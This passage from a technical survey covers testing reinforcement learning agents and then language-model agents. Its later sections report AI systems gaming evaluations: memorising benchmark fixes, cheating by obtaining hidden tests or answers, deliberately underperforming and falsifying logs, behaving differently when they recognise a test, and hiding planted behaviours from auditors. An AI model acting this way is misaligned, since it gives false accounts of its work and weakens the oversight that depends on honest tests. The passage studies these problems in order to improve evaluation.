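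The generic tests alone killed almost half of all the mutants. This may be the most useful result, because developers who use the library get these tests without writing them. The generators for all the tasks took only 68 lines of code. The tests ran in under a minute for every task except Pumping, which took half an hour. Mutation testing of a trained policy, by contrast, can require hundreds of training runs.

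There is less evidence for the learning algorithms themselves. The researchers planted five faults in SARSA and six in Expected SARSA, and seven reusable tests caught all the valid faults. Both programs stored their estimates in tables. Ghaffari expects the specification to work for neural networks too, but updates to a network are harder to test because training it on one state also changes its estimates for other states, whereas changing one entry in a table doesn't affect the others.

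The simulator is also ordinary code, and unlike a neural network, it has branches that a tool can analyse. In one example from the thesis, a function returns a reward of 100 only if the position is exactly 0.5. Random starts would almost never meet that condition, just as random strings almost never spell "bad!". Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns, collects the conditions along each path through the code, and uses a solver to find values that satisfy them. A developer who meant "0.5 or more" could spot the mistake in the list of conditions.

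Ghaffari used the solver's values as starting states for training, and reports that agents learned faster with them. A tester could use the same states as test cases. The method works best for small simulators, because the number of paths through a program can grow exponentially with the number of branches. Most programs with loops have infinitely many paths.

### Why retraining isn't like a patch

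Deleting the faulty line in `crashme` changes its behaviour only for strings that begin with "bad!", which anyone can confirm by reading the code. In a larger program, a tool can find which tests execute the changed lines and rerun only those.

Retraining can change any of a network's weights, and every decision depends on most of them. A policy retrained to keep its balance on steep ground may start to stumble on flat ground. Testers can't tell in advance which old results still hold, so they have to run all the tests again.

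Kang and colleagues measured this in BipedalWalker, the two-legged robot, but not in CARLA, because training there would have taken over a month. They used the crashes that each method had found in 12 hours to retrain the policy. Each training set contained 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 from normal episodes. Each crash step had ten times the weight of a normal step, so crash steps supplied just over half of the training samples. Each method then tested the retrained policy for another 12 hours.

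They also ran each retrained policy on the 1,000 random configurations used to measure the original failure rate. The original policy failed on 16 of them. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published failure and regression rates, assuming that a "regression" is a case that passed before retraining and failed afterwards.

| Source of the crashes | Change in crashes found by the same method | Change in crashes found by random testing | Old failures fixed (of 16) | New failures |
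|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −8% | 10 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | −11% | 12 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +48% | 12 | 13 |
| Diffusion model | −14% | +28% | 14 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −18% | 14 | 14 |
| Quality-diversity search | −42% | +15% | 12 | 15 |

Retraining fixed most of the old failures and introduced about as many new ones. A team that reran only the 16 failed cases would have thought every repair was a success. Some of this turnover may be due to chance, because BipedalWalker doesn't always respond to the same actions in the same way. Running the original policy twice on the same 1,000 cases would show how much, but the results don't include that comparison.

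The first column of changes is also a poor measure of success. The policy retrained on crashes from the quality-diversity search improved the most when the same method tested it again. But random testing found 15% more crashes in it than in the original policy, and MDPFuzz found 31% more. The retrained policy had probably become better at the situations that the quality-diversity search tends to generate and worse at others.

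Only the crashes from SeqDivFuzz led to improvements against all six methods, of 2% to 80%, although SeqDivFuzz found just 85 crashes. Kang and colleagues think this is because SeqDivFuzz discards similar test cases, so the policy learns from more varied crashes. This explanation is plausible, but the published figures don't include the variation between runs, so the ranking may not be reliable.

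A thousand random cases are also too few to detect a small change. After retraining on crashes from random testing, failures rose from 16 to 26, which could be chance. Twelve hours of random testing on the same retrained policy found 8% fewer crashes than before retraining. The longer runs involve hundreds of thousands of cases, so they are better evidence about the overall failure rate. The smaller set still shows which individual cases changed, and somebody can watch those episodes.

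### Repairing a policy with good examples

A record of a crash shows a policy what went wrong but not what it should have done. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, add examples of correct behaviour. Their method starts from the route and the dangerous states that the backtracking search finds in Super Mario Bros.:

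1. A genetic algorithm varies the route to produce many different successful episodes, called demonstrations.
2. The agent trains on these demonstrations as well as on its own experience.
3. The tester starts the agent near the dangerous states and records where it fails.
4. The program selects the parts of the demonstrations that pass safely near those failures. If there are too few, it searches for more.
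5. The agent trains again with the selected examples, and the tester repeats the tests. If any still fail, the process returns to the previous step.

During training, the program keeps the demonstrations in a separate memory and never deletes them, while it gradually replaces the agent's own experiences with newer ones. This should help the agent keep practising situations it would otherwise rarely see.

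Tappler and colleagues tried the method on Super Mario Bros. and on navigation tasks in a grid. They report that it fixed most of the unsafe behaviour they had found, and that simply training for longer did not make the agents safer. This comparison is important because retraining also gives an agent more practice, which alone might have explained the improvement.

However, the repair loop uses the same tests to choose training examples and to judge the result. An agent can learn to pass them without becoming safer elsewhere, as some policies in the BipedalWalker experiment apparently did. A team using this method should keep a separate set of dangerous states that never influences the repair.

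Developers who don't repair an agent usually change some settings or the reward function and train a new one from scratch. Tappler and colleagues compare this to rewriting a program from scratch whenever a test fails. They also point out that published figures for training usually leave out failed attempts. If an agent trained for five million steps was the developer's twentieth attempt, the project may have used 100 million steps.

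### Test suites for the next policy

A test suite built around one policy's failures may be of little use for the next policy. Betten and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing cases that several policies find difficult. They run a set of m trained policies on each candidate and give it this score:

difficulty = (number of policies that fail) / m, or 0 if all of them fail

With five policies, a case that four of them fail scores 0.8. If all five fail, the score is 0 because the case may be impossible. To keep the suite varied, the method uses a grid of behaviours, as MAP-Elites does, and keeps only the hardest case in each cell.

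In four environments, the resulting suites revealed more weaknesses than suites chosen with a single policy. Selecting the suites this way takes more computing time, because every policy has to run every candidate. For 10,000 candidates and five policies, the 50,000 episodes would take about an hour at the MountainCar speed measured earlier and more than ten days at the CARLA speed. A team that expects to train dozens of policies can spread this computing time over all of them.

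The suite is good at finding weaknesses that policies share, but a new policy may have one that none of the others had. The scoring also discards cases that all the policies fail, even if a better policy could pass them. Because the cases are deliberately hard, a 30% failure rate on them is a poor estimate of the failure rate in normal use. A reusable suite therefore works best as an early check, before a team spends money on random runs and a fuzzer for the new policy.

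Running old tests on a new policy should be routine, but different simulators often need different test code. Gimitest, an open-source tool by Gross and colleagues, uses two functions that most reinforcement learning environments share: `reset`, which starts an episode, and `step`, which carries out an action. It wraps both in code that the tester can change.

In the spaceship task, for example, the tester can set the altitude and fuel each time `reset` runs, or add an error to the altitude reading each time `step` runs. Gimitest can log every episode. The changes apply to the environment, so the tester can replace the policy and run the same tests again. Gimitest also works with environments that have several agents.

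A language model can write some of the tests. For CartPole, GPT-4 reads the environment's source code, picks out values such as gravity and the mass of the cart, and writes tests that vary them. A person still has to decide what counts as a failure and whether the altered task is possible.

### Technical obstacles and habits of development

Ghaffari attributes the lack of testing partly to the exploratory way people develop these systems. Researchers often write their own version of an algorithm because they need something new or specific. When it performs badly, they tend to look for the cause in how they modelled the problem, such as the reward or the choice of states, and may never check the code.

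His argument concerns the costs of correcting mistakes late and writing new tests for each project. It doesn't rely on the claim that testing takes half of development cost. He argues mainly from experience, since he and his co-workers didn't measure how often developers skip tests or how many published results contain bugs.

To find out what developers find difficult, Morovati, Tambon and colleagues (2023), in *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development*, labelled 927 posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The most common difficulties were understanding the concepts, using programming libraries correctly and designing the system. Questions about parallel processing and about the libraries and frameworks themselves took longest to get an accepted answer. In a survey of 65 developers, at least 45% had met 18 of the 21 types of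 problem on the researchers' list.

The sample leaves out some of the hardest problems. Morovati and colleagues started with 3,083 posts and kept only those with an accepted answer, which removed 70% of the questions. The time to an answer is also a rough measure of difficulty, since an easy question on an unpopular topic may go unanswered for a long time.

*Deploying Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Haj Yahmed, Abbassi and colleagues, 2023) examines 357 posts about moving trained agents to servers, phones, browsers and game engines. Questions about the environment attracted the most interest, and questions about communication between parts of the system were the hardest to get answered. The paper also describes a change that needs new tests even without retraining. Developers often store a policy's weights with less precision to fit it onto a small device. A rounding error may change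 one action, which changes the next state and possibly every action after it. Developers should therefore test the compressed policy as if it were new.

Neither study specifically examined why developers don't test more, but together with the experiments they help to separate two kinds of obstacle. Some are technical. Training is random, nobody can confine the effects of retraining to one behaviour, and every repeated test in a large simulator takes a lot of computation. Better habits, such as keeping old test cases, can reduce the damage but can't remove these causes.

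Other obstacles are mostly habits. Even in a system that uses neural networks, developers can test the reward function, the condition that ends an episode and a single update, because all three are ordinary code. They can also start from a tested library and keep some test cases out of retraining. Misunderstandings of concepts and libraries are only partly a matter of habit, since developers could learn more but also depend on documentation that other people write.

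## Testing language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and writes a continuation. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it call other programs, known as tools, and adding each result to the text it reads next. A coding agent, for example, can open and edit files and run the changed program. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model so that it writes more of what received a reward in earlier attempts.

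The terms used for MountainCar still apply. The state is the whole text so far, including tool output, and an action is anything the model writes, from a single command to a finished report. Unlike in a small game, there are too many states and actions to list. The task is described in words, such as "fix the bug described below". The reward often comes from software tests, and is 1 if the changed program passes them and 0 if it doesn't. For work that no program can check, such as a reply to a customer, a second language model often grades the result.

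Test cases are easier to produce for these agents because anyone can describe a task in a few sentences, and a language model can write thousands of them. Failures are also easier to study because the record of an episode is text. Many models write out their reasoning before they act (their *chain of thought*), so a developer can often see where an attempt went wrong.

The outcome of a test is harder to judge for a language-model agent, because a task described in words can have many correct solutions. Test coverage is also harder to measure. Prior Random Testing can look for the largest distance between two starting positions, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences. A language model can also sometimes recognise that it is being tested, unlike a MountainCar policy.

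### Software tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from real bug reports and feature requests for 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report or request and the code as it was before the original developer's change. The agent's own change must pass a set of tests that the agent never sees. Some of these tests check that the change fixes the bug or adds the feature, and others check that it hasn't broken anything else.

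Many of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI asked three experts to review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. The result, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is 82 tasks:

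- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details that the task didn't mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses another name fails immediately.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One task describes a single problem with a mathematical function, but its tests come from a repair that dealt with three.
- The other 7 tasks had various flaws.

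The 59.4% rate applies only to the audited tasks, which were ones that o3 found difficult. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may include more. Without inside knowledge, even an excellent model might score no higher than about 84%. The best score had reached 80.9%.

Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the task text for at least some tasks, presumably because the projects are public and were in the training data. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task never mentioned, and the model's chain of thought included it, recalled from the software's release notes. A model may therefore pass by reproducing a memorized repair instead of working one out.

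OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, retracts that advice. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. They found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other review, software engineers, five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

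The best score on these 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70%, so the best model must also have passed some broken tasks, equal to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Memory or lucky guesses could explain some of these passes. Others may come from tests that check too little and let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named such tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%.

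These errors matter even more when the same kind of test determines the reward in training. An agent would then get no reward for a correct repair that uses an unexpected function name, and full reward for an incomplete repair that passes the tests. Checking the tests by hand takes a lot of work and is not fully reliable. Experts did about 5,100 individual reviews to select the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, and at least 82 bad tasks remained.

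### How METR scored cheating

An agent can also pass a sound test without doing the work. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, had this problem when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some tasks, the model got hold of hidden tests or expected answers. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depends on what happens to those attempts:

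| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model tries ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those four attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so the same ten attempts could put the time horizon below, at or above the length of these tasks, depending on how the tester counts cheating.

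The first rule measures how often the model does the work as instructed, which is probably what a customer wants to know. But it can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. The opposite rule gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is hard. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which helps to explain why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

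METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The figures of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on METR noticing the cheating, since an undetected case counts as an honest success.

METR thinks that the wording of the task and the agent's other instructions can affect how often a model cheats. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a weak tendency for models to exploit flaws in a task more often when they reasoned for longer, though the size of the effect differed greatly between models. A tester who reports a score should therefore also report the instructions, the number of cheating attempts and the rule for counting them.

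### When a model recognises a test

Suppose a company tests an agent 299 times for some kind of dishonesty, and it behaves honestly every time. If the test cases resembled real use, this would rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. But a language-model agent may notice signs of a test in what it reads, such as an artificial story or an unusually precise question, and behave differently. The 299 runs are then weak evidence of how it treats customers, and 10,000 more of the same kind wouldn't help.

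Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the difference as

ED = (rate of a behaviour in tests) − (rate in ordinary use)

In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent schemes in 5% of test cases and 25% of cases in use, so ED, the rate in tests minus the rate in use, is −20 percentage points. A company that tolerates scheming in up to 10% of cases would approve this agent based on the tests. The paper also proves that an average over both settings can't reveal this difference, because an agent that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other can have the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

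If an agent deletes a database during a test, it is able to delete a database, however it interpreted the situation. Tests provide much weaker evidence of how often it would do so in use. A claim that the rate in use is below some limit can be completely wrong if tests suppress the behaviour.

The best-known measurement comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In 2025, they examined o3 at different points in the reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. In alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves honestly and follows its developers' intentions, the share of episodes in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. In tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

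According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. Training the model against scheming reduced its covert behaviour but also made it more aware of its situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising tests.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya continued the work in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog. They looked for any reasoning about how someone might score or monitor the model, which is broader than recognising an alignment test. This reasoning became more common during the same training, in tests of ability as well as alignment, and even where the chain of thought didn't get longer. They then compared a late stage of that training with the released model, which had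 also had safety training:

| Test | Reasoning about scoring or monitoring | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | fell from 54.9% to 2.7% | fell from 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming | rose from 23.5% to 54.5% | rose from 1.7% to 10.8% |

The researchers don't yet know whether the apparent success in the first row means that the model has better reasons for behaving well or that it has stopped writing such thoughts down. The second row shows that a model can think about its scoring more and still behave worse.

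This reasoning seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The two rates aren't comparable because they come from different models and count different things.

Searching the chain of thought misses any recognition of a test that the model doesn't write down. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models and found an internal signal in each that separates test questions from real conversations. But when they gave the models 1,000 questions from an honesty test, at least 94% of each model's answers contained no hint that it had noticed a test. The signal hardly predicted which answers contained such a hint. It may partly reflect the style of the questions, because benchmark questions rarely read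 like messages from real users.

Vishwarupe and colleagues cite similar work by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, 16% of the cases in a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations.

Models are better at telling tests from real use when someone asks them directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use. They measured how often each model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76 and 89%. Among the commercial models, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones.

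These scores measure how well a model recognises a test when asked, but a model may not consider unprompted whether it is being tested. The scores also depend on the method. Every model that judged the records found those of real use written by Claude models less test-like, so a different mixture of records can change the ranking.

It is unclear how much recognising a test changes models' behaviour in general. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting results. In one study, strengthening or weakening recognition changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing statements about being in a test had little or no effect on open models' answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a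 test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A high recognition score is therefore a reason to doubt a good test result, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model so often wrote that it was in a test. Testers can instead give the agent the same tasks in two forms, one that looks like a test and one as close as possible to ordinary use, and report both results. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also adjust its internal signals. In one experiment, this made a model trained to behave differently in tests behave during a test as it did with real users.

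### Recording the steps and replacing the model

An agent also contains a lot of ordinary code that connects the model to its tools, and this code is much easier to test. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, describe a method that engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services use:

1. The agent records each step, including every call to the model or a tool, with its inputs and results. This record is called a trace.
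2. Where a test needs predictable behaviour, a stand-in replaces the model. It accepts the same requests but returns fixed replies that the tester wrote. The tester can replace tools in the same way.
3. A program compares the trace with what should have happened.

Suppose a user asks an agent for events in Munich next week. The developers first test the search tool by itself. They then replace the model with a stand-in that always requests this search, and check that the agent calls the tool with the right city and dates. They run the whole agent with the real model only if these tests pass, because each run is slower and costs money.

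The trace also simplifies the oracle. If a user asks the same question in German or Chinese, the correct tool call is the same, so the tester doesn't need a grading model to compare answers across languages. When developers change one tool, they can rerun the tests that involve it before testing the whole agent again. Changing the model itself is more like retraining a policy, because any behaviour may have changed.

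A stand-in for the language model is useful only for testing the rest of the agent. Kohl and colleagues describe a driver-assistance agent whose tests reached 96% coverage of statements and branches, but that figure was measured on 136 statements of hand-written code and excludes the language model.

A test with the real model needs more than one successful run. Ruling out a 5% rate of wrong tool calls with 95% confidence takes 59 runs with no wrong calls.

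A check on the trace can also be too strict, like the tests in SWE-bench. For example, one test requires an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud services to study the system's architecture before it reads the error logs. This order makes sense because different services produce similar error messages, but an agent that found the right cause in another order would fail.

Kohl and colleagues report that their developers diagnosed failures faster and could reuse tests between projects. They describe this evidence as qualitative and say that measuring the benefit would take a large study comparing development with and without such tests.

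### One model auditing another

In an automated audit, one language model writes scenarios, runs them on another model and looks for unwanted behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well such audits work by planting the behaviour first, much as mutation testing plants faults. They trained 56 versions of a model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained each version not to admit to its behaviour.

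The auditor was a smaller Claude model. In each run it questioned one target until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of target and auditing tool had 16 runs.

| What the auditor could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| conversation and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
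| conversation and "honesty steering" | 22.3% |
| conversation and a generator of varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Petri is an open-source auditing program that turns short written instructions into long conversations with the target model. Its summaries made the auditor's overall results slightly worse but helped with some behaviours. In 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, the auditor identified models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, compared with 17 runs without them. For models that withhold information to protect animals, the summaries reduced the number from 60 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's first version with its standard instructions, which mostly describe opportunities for serious sabotage, so these results may underestimate how well Petri works with instructions written for the task.

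Auditing tools can produce false leads. In half of the runs that included Petri's summaries, auditors used their questions to pursue ideas from those summaries, such as self-preservation, which auditors without Petri almost never raised. Honesty steering changes a model's internal signals to make it more honest, but the steered models often output confessions to faults they didn't have.

How the target was trained also made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, while the hardest had learned from examples and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that has picked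 up an unwanted behaviour by accident. Accidental behaviour may be harder to find than planted behaviour, which comes from narrow training that leaves clear traces.

The success rates give little information about false alarms. If each successful run contains one correct guess, about one guess in 28 is right with ordinary conversation, and one in 17 with the best tool. Some of the other guesses may describe real quirks of the original model. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how often the auditor would flag a harmless model. A team that audits its own model doesn't know the answer in advance and would have to investigate all ten guesses.

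A single run is cheap by comparison. At a hypothetical $5 per million tokens, the text that the auditor writes would cost about 13 cents, plus the cost of reading the target's replies. Repeating the audit helps only if each run has a reasonable chance of finding the behaviour. Using ordinary conversation, the auditor found a hidden bias against AI regulation in one kind of model in 1 of 16 runs, while the text generator found it in 15 of 16. At the lower rate, a team would need about 36 runs for a 90% chance of finding the bias at least once.

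*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that trains a limited part of the model on a small, fixed set of examples. This can expose a hidden behaviour even if the tester doesn't know what triggers it, so the tester doesn't have to search for questions that reveal it. The method worked in controlled experiments with planted behaviours, but its designers haven't yet compared it with other auditing methods.
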